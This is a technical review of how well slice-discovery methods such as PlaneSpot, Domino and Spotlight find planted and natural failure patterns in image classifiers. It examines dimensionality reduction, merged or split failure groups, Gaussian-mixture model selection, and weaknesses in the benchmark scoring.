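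The ablation has no version of PlaneSpot that clusters all 512 numbers. The closest comparisons are Spotlight, which searches the full representation and has a discovery rate of 0.79, and the modified Domino, which has a rate of 0.80. Both also differ from PlaneSpot in the algorithm they use to form groups. The results show that two dimensions can be enough for this task and that a simple clustering algorithm works better with few dimensions, but they do not measure how many patterns the reduction itself hides.

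The settings for grouping can matter as much as the dimensionality reduction. Spotlight has a minimum size for the region it returns. Two values of this minimum gave the same discovery rate, 0.88, on the tuning configurations, but Spotlight's ability to detect patterns with five, six or seven feature values differed noticeably between them. A network with both common and rare failures may therefore have no single best setting. An analyst working on a real network also has no known patterns to tune on.

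### Photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large collection in which people have labelled everyday objects. The networks had to detect an animal, a vehicle or a piece of furniture. The planted patterns were either broad, such as zebras, or narrow, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. The training photographs in each pattern again had false labels.

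Planting failures was harder in photographs. Even if every training photograph of an elephant with a person is labelled "no animal", a network may still recognise most such elephants in new photographs. Plumb and colleagues kept a network only if its recall was at least 20 points lower on every planted pattern than on other images, and 65 of 90 networks qualified. They also lowered the thresholds for precision and coverage to 0.5, so a method can get credit for a pattern even if half of the images in its groups are irrelevant and half of the pattern's images are missing from them.

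A smaller experiment used OpenImages, another labelled collection. The task was to distinguish birds from other animals, and the patterns were kinds of bird, such as chickens. The precision threshold was 0.5 and the coverage threshold was only 0.3.

| Method | Discovery rate, COCO | Discovery rate, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Domino | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Spotlight | 0.14 | 0.56 |
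| Barlow | 0.09 | 0.39 |

PlaneSpot came first on both collections, but its lead over Domino is within about one and a half standard errors on COCO and less than one on OpenImages. For an analyst, it matters more that PlaneSpot missed over half of the patterns on COCO despite the lenient thresholds, so its 0.88 on generated images is a poor guide to its performance on photographs. The higher rate on OpenImages may just reflect the lower threshold for coverage, and the patterns there were all broad.

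Replacing scvis with t-SNE left the rate on COCO at 0.48, while PCA lowered it to 0.33. The three reduction methods therefore ranked in a similar order on generated images and photographs. Plumb and colleagues did not vary the number of dimensions on COCO.

They had to train further networks to study the number and the breadth of the patterns separately. In the original set, networks with several planted patterns had learned fewer of the narrow ones, so an effect of one factor could have looked like an effect of the other. When they varied one factor at a time, they again found that methods generally do worse when there are more patterns, and worse on narrow patterns than on broad ones. Domino beat PlaneSpot when a network had a single broad pattern, but PlaneSpot was better when a network had several.

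### How planted failures differ from natural ones

Few real failures come from mislabelling every training image of a certain kind, so Plumb and colleagues tried more natural ways to plant failures in 50 SpotCheck configurations. When they flipped half of the labels in a pattern, 36 of the 50 networks learned all the intended failures. When they flipped 30%, only 5 did. When they left the patterns out of the training data, none did, because the networks recognised squares in the unfamiliar pictures too.

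False labels may make a pattern unusually easy to see. Training rewards the network for answering "no square" on the pattern's pictures and "square" on the others, so the representation has to keep the two apart. When a network fails on zebras at night because it has seen few of them, training does not force this separation. False labels may also make patterns harder to tell apart from one another, because all the patterns with squares have the same false label and training does not push the network to distinguish them. Consistent with this, merged patterns accounted for a large share of the misses. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether planted failures differ from natural ones.

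In the experiments on photographs, a network may also appear to have learned a planted failure when it fails on only part of it. Suppose its recall on elephants with people is 20 points too low because it misses elephants with riders. A method that returns exactly the images with riders has found the true failure, but it may get no credit because its group covers too little of the planted one. Networks trained on photographs also have natural failures, which a method may find but the scoring ignores.

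### A less favourable comparison

Yu and colleagues compared PlaneSpot with other methods on 886 settings from the benchmark that accompanied Domino, and PlaneSpot came last. For each method, they took the ten images it placed most firmly in its group and computed the share that belonged to the known pattern.

| Cause of the failure | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Domino | Yu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
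| Misleading correlation in the training data | 26% | 32% | 36% | 47% |
| Rare kind of image | 18% | 29% | 53% | 61% |
| Partly false labels | 29% | 43% | 52% | 61% |

This test differs from Plumb and colleagues' in several ways. Yu and colleagues ran the methods on CLIP representations, whereas PlaneSpot normally uses the classifier's own. They scored only the worst pattern in each setting, so a method gained nothing by keeping different failures separate. They also compared PlaneSpot with their own method, which looks for images with high loss and many links to one another.

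The failures in the benchmark may also have been weaker. Yu and colleagues noticed that the network did better than average on many of the supposed failure patterns, so they kept only the one on which it did worst. According to Plumb and colleagues, at most 30% of the labels in a pattern were deliberately wrong, and their own networks rarely learned a failure at that rate. When a network fails only slightly more often on a pattern than on other images, the confidence coordinate separates the pattern from them less clearly.

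These differences make the results compatible, but also limit what PlaneSpot's success on SpotCheck shows. PlaneSpot has done well when the representation comes from the failing network and the failure is severe. With CLIP representations and milder failures, the same two-dimensional clustering mostly returned images from outside the failure pattern.

The results on complete datasets are more mixed. For blond people in CelebA, accuracy was 76% overall, 68% in PlaneSpot's group and 35% in Domino's. For chest X-rays of healthy patients, it was 91% overall, 70% in PlaneSpot's group and 88% in Domino's. A group with nearly average accuracy is unlikely to be a severe failure pattern, though low accuracy alone doesn't make a group a real one.

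### Failing images from cars

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison from car safety, testing 99 combinations of ways to reduce and cluster images on six networks. Four process computer-generated images to detect a driver's gaze, closed eyes or head position, or who is sitting in the back of a car. The other two process real road images to predict the steering angle or locate other cars.

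Each combination has three parts. The first is a list of numbers for each image, and there were eleven sources for it:

- four networks trained on ImageNet, each used both unchanged and after further training on images from the task;
- an autoencoder;
- two kinds of heatmap that show how much each pixel or neuron influenced the tested network's output.

The second part is the reduction, which is PCA to ten dimensions, UMAP to two, or none. The third is the clustering algorithm. K-means assigns each image to the nearest of several centres. DBSCAN joins images in dense regions using one distance threshold for the whole dataset, and HDBSCAN lets the threshold differ between clusters. The three parts give $11\times3\times3=99$ combinations, 72 of which use features from an ImageNet network instead of the network that failed.

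Attaoui and colleagues planted 29 failures by altering images that the networks had handled correctly. They darkened, blurred or shrank images, added noise, drew masks or sunglasses on drivers, and placed objects such as a washing machine on the back seat. They then clustered only images that the networks got wrong. The head-position network, for example, had 90 failing images for each of eight alterations, plus 90 of its ordinary errors.

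The purity of a cluster is the largest share of its images that come from one planted failure. A failure counts as covered if it makes up at least 90% of some cluster. This is a high standard for precision, but unlike coverage in SpotCheck, it does not require the clusters to contain a minimum share of the failure's images.

Attaoui and colleagues recommend combining VGG-16, an ImageNet network used unchanged, with UMAP and DBSCAN. Averaged over the six tested networks, this combination had a purity of 94.3% and covered 96.7% of the failures. Replacing VGG-16 with Inception-V3, another ImageNet network, covered all 29 failures at a slightly lower purity of 90.7%.

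Their full results allow a direct comparison of reduced and unreduced features. The figures below are coverage averaged over the four unchanged ImageNet networks.

| Clustering algorithm | No reduction (512 or 2,048 numbers) | PCA, 10 dimensions | UMAP, 2 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | 42% | 46% | 95% |
| HDBSCAN | 66% | 37% | 42% |
| K-means | 66% | 42% | 73% |

The benefit of reducing features to two dimensions depends on the clustering algorithm. UMAP raised coverage for all four ImageNet networks when clustering with DBSCAN, in one case from 19% to 90%, but the unreduced features did better for three of the four with HDBSCAN. This is probably because UMAP largely evens out differences in density. That helps DBSCAN, which has only one distance threshold, but HDBSCAN can adapt to different densities without UMAP.

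PCA had ten dimensions and UMAP had two, so PCA's poor results do not show that linear methods are worse with the same number of dimensions. Attaoui and colleagues chose both numbers using only the head-position network. They accepted two dimensions for UMAP because the silhouette score was similar with and without the reduction. The similar scores are weak evidence for that choice, because UMAP can change the score without changing which images are neighbours.

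DBSCAN also made coverage easier by producing many small clusters. A small cluster can easily be pure, and one pure cluster is enough to cover a failure. The recommended combination divided the 28 failures it covered into 174 clusters, about six per failure. Across all the experiments, three quarters of its clusters had at most 13 images. An engineer would learn, for example, that the network fails on dark images, but would have to notice that several clusters show the same problem.

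Clustering only the failing images is simpler than PlaneSpot's task because there are no correctly classified images to separate from the failures. But a cluster of dark images shows only that some dark images fail. To find out whether the network does much worse on dark images than on others, an engineer also has to count the dark images it gets right.

### Rare and naturally occurring failures in the car networks

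In their first experiment, Attaoui and colleagues used equal numbers of images for each failure. They then drew ten new sets of failing images for each tested network, randomly varying the number of images per failure, and called a failure infrequent if it made up less than 18% of a set. The recommended combination covered all the frequent failures and 85% of the infrequent ones. Its average coverage was above 90% for failures that made up between 5% and 20% of a set, but no combination did well on failures below 5%.

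K-means on unreduced VGG-16 features covered 86% of the frequent failures but only 51% of the infrequent ones. Adding UMAP lowered K-means' coverage of infrequent failures to 46%. The advantage for infrequent failures came from using UMAP together with DBSCAN.

Naturally occurring failures are harder to score because nobody knows exactly why each image failed. For three of the networks, Attaoui and colleagues used the settings of the simulator that produced the images. The gaze network, for instance, sorts gaze directions into eight labels and is likely to fail when the eye points close to the boundary between two labels. They treated failing images near each boundary as one failure, and did the same for extreme head positions and half-closed eyes.

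The recommended combination covered all of these failures with an average purity of 87%. However, this experiment also used a looser definition of coverage, in which each cluster covered its most common failure, however small that failure's share. A method that returns many clusters therefore has more chances to cover every failure. VGG-16 with UMAP and K-means had the same purity but covered only 51% of the failures.

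Heatmaps of the tested network's own neurons, again with UMAP and DBSCAN, produced the purest clusters of natural failures, at 92%. For planted failures, heatmaps had done worse than ImageNet features. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that heatmaps cannot capture a change that affects the whole image, such as blur, while a general-purpose network easily can. Most of the planted failures involved such changes, so the experiment may overstate how well an outside network's features would separate subtler failures.

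### Recent tests on species and object classes

Two studies from 2026 compare different numbers of dimensions on images with known classes. Both test whether clusters in the reduced space match groups that people recognise, but neither looks for a model's failures.

In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) clustered photographs of 60 species of mammals and birds, with 200 images per species in each test. They measured success with the V-measure, which is 1 if every cluster contains a single species and every species is in a single cluster. They took features from DINOv3, a large network trained without labels. Reducing these to two dimensions with t-SNE and clustering them with HDBSCAN gave a V-measure of 0.94. With UMAP in place of t-SNE, the V-measure was 0.90 in two dimensions and matched t-SNE's 0.94 in 32.

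When a species had too few images to form a cluster, t-SNE left most of those images as outliers, while UMAP put most of them into clusters of similar species. t-SNE's result is safer for finding failures because an analyst can inspect the outliers, but can easily overlook a few failing images inside a large cluster of similar, correctly classified ones.

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) clustered CIFAR-10 images using features from DINOv2, an earlier network in the same family. Reducing the features to 20 dimensions with UMAP raised the accuracy with which the clusters matched the ten classes from 75.1% to 81.8%. On a mixture of web image collections that are hard to tell apart, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 47.0%. The paper concludes that UMAP preserves real structure without inventing any. Better agreement with known labels supports the claim that UMAP preserves structure, but it cannot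 rule out false clusters within a class, where an analyst would be looking for failures.

### Looking at plots of real classifiers

Two-dimensional embeddings have uses besides PlaneSpot's automatic clustering. Plumb and colleagues also searched scvis plots of ordinary classifiers, which had no planted failures, for patterns that other researchers had reported.

Several failure patterns were easy to see in the plots. A classifier for COCO was less confident about baseball gloves in photographs without people. The plot also showed two problems that the earlier work had not reported, with gloves held by people away from a baseball field and with black-and-white team portraits. Cups without a dining table formed another region of low confidence, which included cups in bathrooms, in bedrooms and living rooms, and in sports stadiums. Ties in photographs without people also stood out, including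 a separate group of cats wearing ties. For an ImageNet classifier, the plot showed that brown hogs were harder to classify than pink ones. Some plots also contained groups of images with wrong labels, which an analyst should correct instead of treating as failures of the classifier.

The plot shows where confidence is low, but not why. For example, a classifier may miss cups in stadiums because it relies on tables to recognise cups, or because the cups are so small that shrinking the photograph to the network's input size leaves only a few pixels of each. Both explanations fit the plot, but the two problems need different fixes.

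Other patterns were less clear. The plot did not show the failure on tiger cats that Barlow had reported, although Plumb and colleagues saw that the classifier had trouble with grey tiger cats indoors. Images of frisbees without dogs or people looked more like scattered outliers than a cluster. A Gaussian mixture would probably miss them, because it fits clouds of points.

Some regions also had no clear edge. The classifier's confidence fell gradually towards the region of images showing gloves away from a baseball field, and it was already reduced in the surrounding images, nearly all of which did show a field. A loose boundary would include many images that do not fit the description, while a tight one would leave out images on which the classifier also struggles. Plumb and colleagues note that many of the patterns formed small clusters or unusual shapes that a standard clustering algorithm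 would probably not return, and suggest that people could refine the boundaries by hand.

This inspection is weaker evidence than the counts from SpotCheck because, as with the blond men in CelebA, Plumb and colleagues mostly knew which pattern to look for and did not measure how well the region they highlighted matched it. Someone who starts with an unlabelled plot has to choose among many low-confidence regions, some of which contain images with no common description.

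They also plotted training images, on which networks make few mistakes. A failure that appears only on new images could be missing from such a plot. Training tends to pull the training images of a class together, so a plot of new images might also separate some patterns better.

One case came closer to real discovery. Plumb and colleagues asked a colleague to choose an ImageNet class for which they knew of no reported failures, and the colleague chose "library". The plot showed that the model had low confidence on photographs of library buildings from the outside, even when a sign identified the building, and on photographs of a single bookshelf. The low confidence on bookshelves may be due to a problem with the labels, because ImageNet has a separate class for bookcases.

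## Distinct failures merged into one group

A wrong merge is a candidate group or description that combines distinct failure patterns. For example, the ImageNet classifier that performed poorly on libraries had low confidence on buildings seen from outside and on single bookshelves. These are two failures, but a discovery method could easily return them as one group because the classifier's confidence is low on both.

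Distinct failures often need different fixes. When Plumb and colleagues plotted the neckties in COCO, they saw that the network had low confidence on ties with teddy bears and on ties in photographs of buses. In the bus photographs, the tie is often the driver's and very small, so the network may have too few pixels to recognise it. Larger input images might fix that, but would probably do little for the ties with teddy bears.

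### Merged groups and impure groups

Suppose a classifier misclassifies every image in patterns A and B. The table shows three possible groups of 100 images and uses a precision threshold of 0.8.

| Contents of the group | Error rate | Highest precision | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 from A, 40 from B | 100% | 0.6 | neither pattern |
| 80 from A, 20 from B | 100% | 0.8 | A |
| 60 from A, 40 that the classifier gets right | 60% | 0.6 | neither pattern |

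The first group wrongly merges two failure patterns. The third is impure because it mixes failures with images the model handles well. Both groups have the same precision, but an analyst can spot the impure group from its error rate, while the merged group looks perfect. PlaneSpot ranks groups by error rate times number of errors, so the merged group scores 100, the two patterns would score 60 and 40 separately, and the impure group scores 36.

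The second group also wrongly merges A and B, but the scoring rules count it as belonging to A. If no other group contains B's images, B is missing from the results. At the 0.5 threshold that Plumb and colleagues used for photographs, the 60–40 group also counts as belonging to A.

PlaneSpot's false discovery rate of 0.02 does not show that it rarely merges failures, because Plumb and colleagues left out every network on which a method covered no pattern. If a method merges a network's only two patterns into one group, split 60–40, it covers neither, so that network is left out.

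People can lose the smaller pattern in the same way. Johnson and colleagues asked participants for a single description that fitted as many of a group's 20 displayed images as possible. For an 80–20 group, participants following this instruction would describe A and ignore about four images. The descriptions fitted an average of 13 of the 20 images for both Domino and PlaneSpot.

Three participants described each of the 40 groups from these two methods. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, including "broccoli on pizza", and all three disagreed for 30%. Merged groups would produce such disagreement, but so would impure groups or participants noticing different features of the same images. The results cast doubt on the assumption that each group is a single failure, but they don't show how many groups contain two failures.

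A description of a failure can also be impure. Earlier research had found that an ImageNet classifier relied on hands to recognise tench, a fish that anglers like to be photographed with. This suggested that the classifier fails on tench without people. Plumb and colleagues saw in the scvis plot that it did about as well on tench in nets as on tench held by people, and that the problem was with tench underwater. They checked this on 40 web images of each kind, and the classifier recognised all 40 of the held fish, 39 of the netted ones and 35 of those underwater. "Tench without people" therefore combined underwater tench, where the classifier is weaker, with netted tench, which it recognises almost perfectly. That weakness is mild, though, and the evidence for it is five errors.

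### Which images the methods miss

To find out why methods miss patterns, Plumb and colleagues took every SpotCheck pattern that a method had failed to cover and sorted its images into four categories.

- **Not returned:** no group contains the image.
- **Found:** the image is in a group that belongs to the pattern, but such groups contain too few of the pattern's images to cover it.
- **Merged:** the image is in a group that does not belong to its pattern, but at least 80% of that group comes from known patterns of any kind.
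- **Impure:** in every group that contains the image, less than 80% comes from known patterns.

They averaged the shares over each network's missed patterns, then over all networks with at least one missed pattern. The second column below follows from the discovery rates.

| Method | Patterns missed | Not returned | Found | Merged | Impure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 12% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
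| Barlow | 57% | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Domino | 36% | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Spotlight | 21% | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Each row should add up to 1, because every image falls into exactly one category. Spotlight's row adds up to 0.96, a larger gap than rounding could cause.

PlaneSpot has the largest merged share, but this does not mean it merges the most, because the share covers only missed patterns and PlaneSpot misses the fewest. Multiplying the merged share by the share of patterns missed gives a rough estimate of the percentage of all patterns each method loses to merging: 7% for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, 13% for Domino and 22% for Barlow. The estimate is rough because a network with one missed pattern counts as much in the merged share as a network with three.

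When PlaneSpot misses a pattern, practically none of the pattern's images are in a precise enough group. Spotlight placed almost half of the images from its missed patterns in precise groups. A lower coverage threshold would therefore count some of Spotlight's missed patterns as found, but hardly any of PlaneSpot's.

Plumb and colleagues also suggest that a method should divide up the whole set of images, because only Spotlight left many images out of its groups. Barlow was the only method with more impure images than merged ones, and it also had a low discovery rate. Plumb and colleagues take both results as a sign that decision trees, which split the images on one entry of the representation at a time, are a poor way to form groups.

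### Is the clustering at fault?

A method may merge two patterns because its clustering algorithm is poor or because the representation never separated them. Plumb and colleagues argue that the methods are at fault, not the representation.

1. They know every failure pattern in SpotCheck, so they can tell when a group joins distinct ones.
2. They picked the ten networks on which PlaneSpot's merging was most severe, where merged groups contained at least half of the images from missed patterns.
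3. In the scvis plots of eight of these ten networks, the patterns were easy to separate by eye.
4. scvis computes the plot from the representation, so patterns that are separate in the plot are also separate in the representation.
5. The methods therefore lost a distinction that the representation contained.

The fourth step is right in a narrow sense. Because the encoder is a function, two separate regions of the plot must come from two separate regions of the representation, but those regions may have no gap between them. For example, if images are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the encoder stretches the piece between 0.49 and 0.51 across half the width of the plot, the plot will show two clusters with only 2% of the images between them. The t-SNE term in the scvis objective can encourage such false gaps.

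If the gap between two groups exists only in the plot, PlaneSpot is still at fault for merging them, because it fits its mixture model to the plotted coordinates. Spotlight may not be at fault, because it searches the full representation, where there may be no gap. The plots are very weak evidence about Domino and Barlow, since both methods take their representations from other networks. The inspection therefore supports the conclusion that PlaneSpot is at fault, but not that discovery methods in general are.

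The third step depends on what "easy to separate" means. Plumb and colleagues knew which pattern each image came from, so two touching clouds could look separate to them when an analyst would see a single region of low confidence. A stricter test would show people unlabelled plots, some with one pattern and some with two, and ask how many patterns they see. Ten plots is also a small sample. Even if they were drawn at random from networks with severe merging, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 45% and 97%.

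### How a Gaussian mixture merges small patterns

PlaneSpot could merge distinct failures even when their clouds are well separated, because of how it chooses the number of clouds. It uses the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra cloud, so it adds one only if the log-likelihood, $\ln L$, rises enough to offset the penalty. In three coordinates, $\ln L$ must rise by at least $5\ln n$ for $n$ images.

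For a class of 2,000 images, the extra cloud must raise the log-likelihood by at least 38. If the cloud is for a pattern of 20 images, that is 1.9 per image, so the new mixture must make each one about seven times as likely as before. In seventeen coordinates (16 from scvis plus the confidence), the minimum is 650, or 32.5 per image, and each image would have to become about $10^{14}$ times as likely.

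How far apart must two patterns be to meet this requirement? Suppose one cloud contains two patterns with $m$ images between them, a share $\pi$ of which comes from the first. Both patterns have the same spread, and their centres are $d$ standard deviations apart. If they don't overlap, giving each its own cloud raises $\ln L$ by

$$m\left[\tfrac12\ln\bigl(1+\pi(1-\pi)d^2\bigr)+\pi\ln\pi+(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)\right].$$

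The first term is the benefit of using a separate cloud for each pattern instead of one for both. The other terms are negative because each new cloud has a smaller share of the images than the old one. Setting the total equal to 38 gives the smallest distance at which the criterion favours a split.

| Images in the two patterns | Smallest distance for a split, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 10.1 |
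| 40 and 40 | 6.1 |
| 60 and 40 | 5.5 |
| 100 and 100 | 4.4 |

Two patterns of 20 images whose centres are six standard deviations apart would have an empty band between them, typically more than two standard deviations wide. Most people would see two groups, but the criterion would still favour one. That fits what Plumb and colleagues saw in the eight plots, although they did not check whether the criterion caused the merges. The algorithm that fits the mixture can also converge to a poor solution.

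In seventeen coordinates, two patterns of 20 images and equal spread would have to be tens of millions of standard deviations apart to be split into separate groups. Differences in shape make a split easier, and small samples always differ in shape by chance, but chance differences between two such patterns add only about 190 to $\ln L$, and a split requires 650. Merging may therefore explain why PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell to 0.53 with 16 scvis dimensions. This is an inference, since Plumb and colleagues did not sort the missed images separately for each number of dimensions.

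It also depends on the covariance type, which determines the shapes the clouds can take. Plumb and colleagues do not state which type PlaneSpot uses, and the figures so far are for the most flexible one. *Gaussian Mixture Model Selection*, a worked example from the scikit-learn software library, compares four types. For 2,000 images, an extra cloud has to raise $\ln L$ by the following amounts.

| Covariance type | Permitted shapes | 3 coordinates | 17 coordinates |
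|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Any ellipsoid | 38 | 650 |
| Diagonal | Ellipsoids aligned with the axes | 27 | 133 |
| Spherical | Balls of any size | 19 | 72 |
| Tied | One ellipsoid shape for all clouds | 15 | 68 |

With diagonal covariance, the requirement for a 20-image pattern in seventeen coordinates would be 6.7 per image, which would explain the poor results much less well. The covariance type matters less in three coordinates. Simpler types also have a drawback, since a mixture of spherical clouds may need several clouds to fit one elongated pattern.

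### What a wrong merge costs

An analyst who describes only the larger failure in a merged group will probably repair only that failure. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) measured how such a repair affects a second failure. They pasted cars onto backgrounds, added another object beside each car, and trained networks to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of urban cars had an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% had an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars had country backgrounds and country objects at the same rates. A network could therefore use the background or the object as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in training but isn't part of the car.

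A ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 97.6% accurate on images with the same mix of scenes as the training set. Its accuracy was 15 points lower when only the background was unusual for the car, 11 points lower when only the object was, and 69 points lower when both were.

Li and colleagues then tried four standard repair methods that need labels for the shortcut. Given labels for the object only, all four reduced the accuracy drop for unusual objects, and two removed it. But the drop for unusual backgrounds grew from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2. In the worst case, accuracy on these images fell from 82% to 33%. With labels for the background only, the drop for unusual objects grew from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. When a network can no longer rely on the object, it probably relies more on the background, which still predicts the label 95% of the time.

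One-sided repairs did reduce the accuracy drop when both the background and the object were unusual, from about 69 points to between 25 and 65 in all eight cases. With labels for both shortcuts, each method reduced the drop from an unusual background alone and from an unusual object alone, but accuracy on images like the training set fell by 6 to 27 points.

Automatic methods also tended to catch one shortcut at a time. One, EIIL, infers the shortcut labels from a partly trained network. After one pass through the training data, the network relied mainly on the background, and EIIL reduced the background drop to 4.2 points while the object drop rose to 24.7. When EIIL used the network after two passes, the background drop was 21.5 points and the object drop was 6.8.

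The effects on ordinary photographs were much smaller. Many ImageNet training images of cartons have a watermark, so networks learned to associate watermarks with cartons. For a ResNet-50 with its last layer retrained, adding a watermark to test images raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points. Training on images with altered textures made the network less dependent on texture, but raised the watermark's effect to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images.

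Li and colleagues gave their repair methods accurate labels for one shortcut, whereas a merged group contains images from both patterns. A developer who collects new training images similar to all those in the group may repair both failures without knowing there are two. The danger is greater when the developer works from a description that mentions only one of the failures.

### Ways to avoid wrong merges

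Collecting more test images helps, because the gain from a split grows in proportion to the number of images while the criterion's penalty grows only with its logarithm. If a class grows from 2,000 images to 4,000, and two patterns in it grow from 20 images each to 40, the smallest distance at which the criterion separates them falls from 10.1 to 6.4 standard deviations. An analyst who has no more images can cluster a suspicious group again by itself. The penalty then depends on the 40 images in the group rather than all 2,000 in the class, which reduces the distance from 10.1 to 6.0.

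A more direct way to get finer groups is to lower the penalty. Under the Akaike information criterion, the penalty does not depend on the number of images, and a new cloud in three coordinates has to raise $\ln L$ by only 10. Two patterns of 20 images would then split when they are 4.7 standard deviations apart. In scikit-learn's example, both criteria choose the right mixture, but its developers consider the Bayesian one better for identifying the true model. With a lower penalty, the mixture will more often divide a single pattern or fit a cloud to noise. Coverage counts the pieces of a divided pattern together, so the score may not drop. But small pieces rank lower, and if the analyst looks at only ten groups, pieces of one large failure can keep a rare one out of those ten.

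Density-based algorithms such as DBSCAN do not penalize additional clusters. They separate two islands when the gap is wide enough, even if each island has only a few images. In the car-safety experiments of Attaoui and colleagues, DBSCAN did better than K-means on UMAP coordinates, under a score that gave no credit for badly merged clusters. But those experiments clustered only failing images, and Plumb and colleagues did not try PlaneSpot with a density-based algorithm.

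Density-based clustering also needs a gap between two patterns to separate them. DBSCAN joins patterns that touch or that a few stray images connect. A distance threshold small enough to separate two tight patterns may break up a loose one. DBSCAN would probably discard patterns that look like scattered outliers, such as the frisbees without dogs or people.

Plumb and colleagues suggest letting people draw the boundaries on the plot. A person can open images from opposite ends of a low-confidence region, notice that they show different things, and adjust the boundary. Several interactive tools already displayed such plots when Plumb and colleagues wrote, but nobody had systematically compared these tools with automatic clustering.

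Seeing more images from each group may also help. Several participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues wanted to see how the model performed on images beyond the 20 shown. Johnson and colleagues also propose that a team discuss several candidate descriptions of the same group. If a group merges distinct failures, the team would need to be able to keep more than one description, which the study's instructions did not allow.

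## One general failure spread over several groups

An embedding groups images by overall similarity, while a failure may depend on a single feature. Suppose a network misses neckties when nobody is in the picture. In its representation, the squared distance between two images grows by 4 if only one of them contains a person, and by 9 if their settings differ, such as a living room and a shop. The squared distance from a tie on a living-room chair is then 9 to a tie in a shop window, which the network also misses, but only 4 to a tie worn by a man in a living room, which it recognises. An embedding that keeps nearest neighbours together will separate the two missed ties, and the one failure will appear in two places.

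Plumb and colleagues saw this in real images of neckties from COCO. In their scvis plot, the model had low confidence on "ties without people", but the images of cats wearing ties lay apart from the others, so a discovery method would probably return them as a separate group. Patterns defined by an absence are especially likely to split this way, because images that merely lack a person can differ in everything else. PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate does not bring the cats and the other ties together in one group. Their confidence is similar, but two clouds still fit two compact groups far apart on the plane better than one wide cloud does, provided each group has enough images.

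Plumb and colleagues report that they often had to merge several groups to reach the most general description of a pattern. Two of their four examples, ties without people and cups without dining tables, are failures. The other two, blond women and grey tiger cats outdoors, are comparison groups, so being spread over several groups is a problem for broad descriptions in general. They recommend that discovery methods suggest possible merges. However, most of these descriptions came from earlier studies, which gave them a reason to look for matching images in several places.

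### Descriptions that are too narrow

An analyst who looks at only one piece of a general failure may draw a false conclusion. The example of the men with glasses comes from sample images that Eyuboglu and colleagues published, from groups that Domino had found in photographs of celebrities. In another group, the true pattern was people with brown hair, but as Plumb and colleagues point out, the images showed women with brown hair. In a third, the true pattern was smiling people, and the images showed smiling women. From these two groups, the classifier could easily seem biased against women.

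These groups count as successes for Domino. Eyuboglu and colleagues picked them at random from 45 cases in which over 80% of the top 25 images came from the true pattern and Domino's five best descriptions included the pattern's exact name. They measured only precision, which is perfect for a group made up entirely of brown-haired women. The evidence that the groups are narrow is weak, though, because they show only three or four images per group, and men may have appeared further down the list. An analyst who also read the descriptions would have seen "brown hair" among them.

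A description that is too narrow is hard to catch because it is true. Suppose a classifier has the following accuracies on 4,000 photographs.

| Kind of image | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Women with brown hair | 600 | 60% |
| Men with brown hair | 400 | 60% |
| Other women | 1,500 | 90% |
| Other men | 1,500 | 90% |

The classifier is right on 60% of brown-haired women and 86% of all other images. The gap exceeds 20 points, so "women with brown hair" meets the definition of a failure pattern, and a fresh sample of such women would confirm it. But the classifier is right on 81% of all women and 84% of all men, and this small difference arises only because a larger share of the women have brown hair. To discover that the failure isn't specific to women, the analyst has to compare brown-haired women with brown-haired men, who may be in a different part of the plot.

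### Combining groups without an answer key

The coverage score counts all the groups that belong to a pattern together, assuming that a person can combine them. Plumb and colleagues think combining them is very hard for an algorithm, and they found that some methods didn't work on SpotCheck unless the score counted groups this way. If a pattern fixes five of a dataset's eight features, the other three can divide it into as many as eight kinds of picture, and a method may return several of them separately.

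The rule is reasonable for comparing methods, but an analyst cannot apply it. To decide whether a group belongs to a pattern, the analyst would already have to know the pattern, which is what they are trying to find. For example, an analyst might have one group of cats wearing ties and another of teddy bears wearing ties. Both groups fit "ties without people", "ties on animals and toys" and "ties indoors". The rule gives no way to choose among these descriptions, which lead to different predictions about a tie in a shop window.

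PlaneSpot's discovery rate of 0.88 is therefore calculated as if a person always combined the right groups and never the wrong ones. The students in the study by Johnson and colleagues described each group separately, so their results do not show how well people combine groups.

### Several correct counts of the same failures

Someone who knows which images fail may still be unable to tell how many failures there are. One example is a network that fails on every picture with stripes, a circle or both, a kind that Plumb and colleagues excluded from SpotCheck. If there are 400 pictures, 100 for each combination of stripes or no stripes with a circle or no circle, the network fails on 300. In this example, the answer key divides those 300 into two patterns, "stripes" (200 pictures) and "a circle without stripes" (100 pictures).

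A method that returns "a circle" and "stripes without a circle" finds the same 300 pictures, but its discovery rate is zero at thresholds of 0.8. The table applies the same scoring to other ways of describing the 300 pictures.

| Groups returned | Discovery rate, thresholds of 0.8 | Discovery rate, thresholds of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes; a circle without stripes | 1 | 1 |
| A circle; stripes without a circle | 0 | 1 |
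| Stripes; a circle (overlapping) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stripes only; a circle only; both | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes or a circle, as one group | 0 | 0.5 |

At the lower thresholds that Plumb and colleagues used for COCO, the circle group belongs to both patterns, because half of its pictures lie in each, and the score rises from zero to perfect. The division into three groups scores perfectly at either set of thresholds, and would still do so if the other pair were the correct answer. The discovery rate therefore rewards splitting as finely as possible, and a high rate doesn't show that a method returns the right number of groups.

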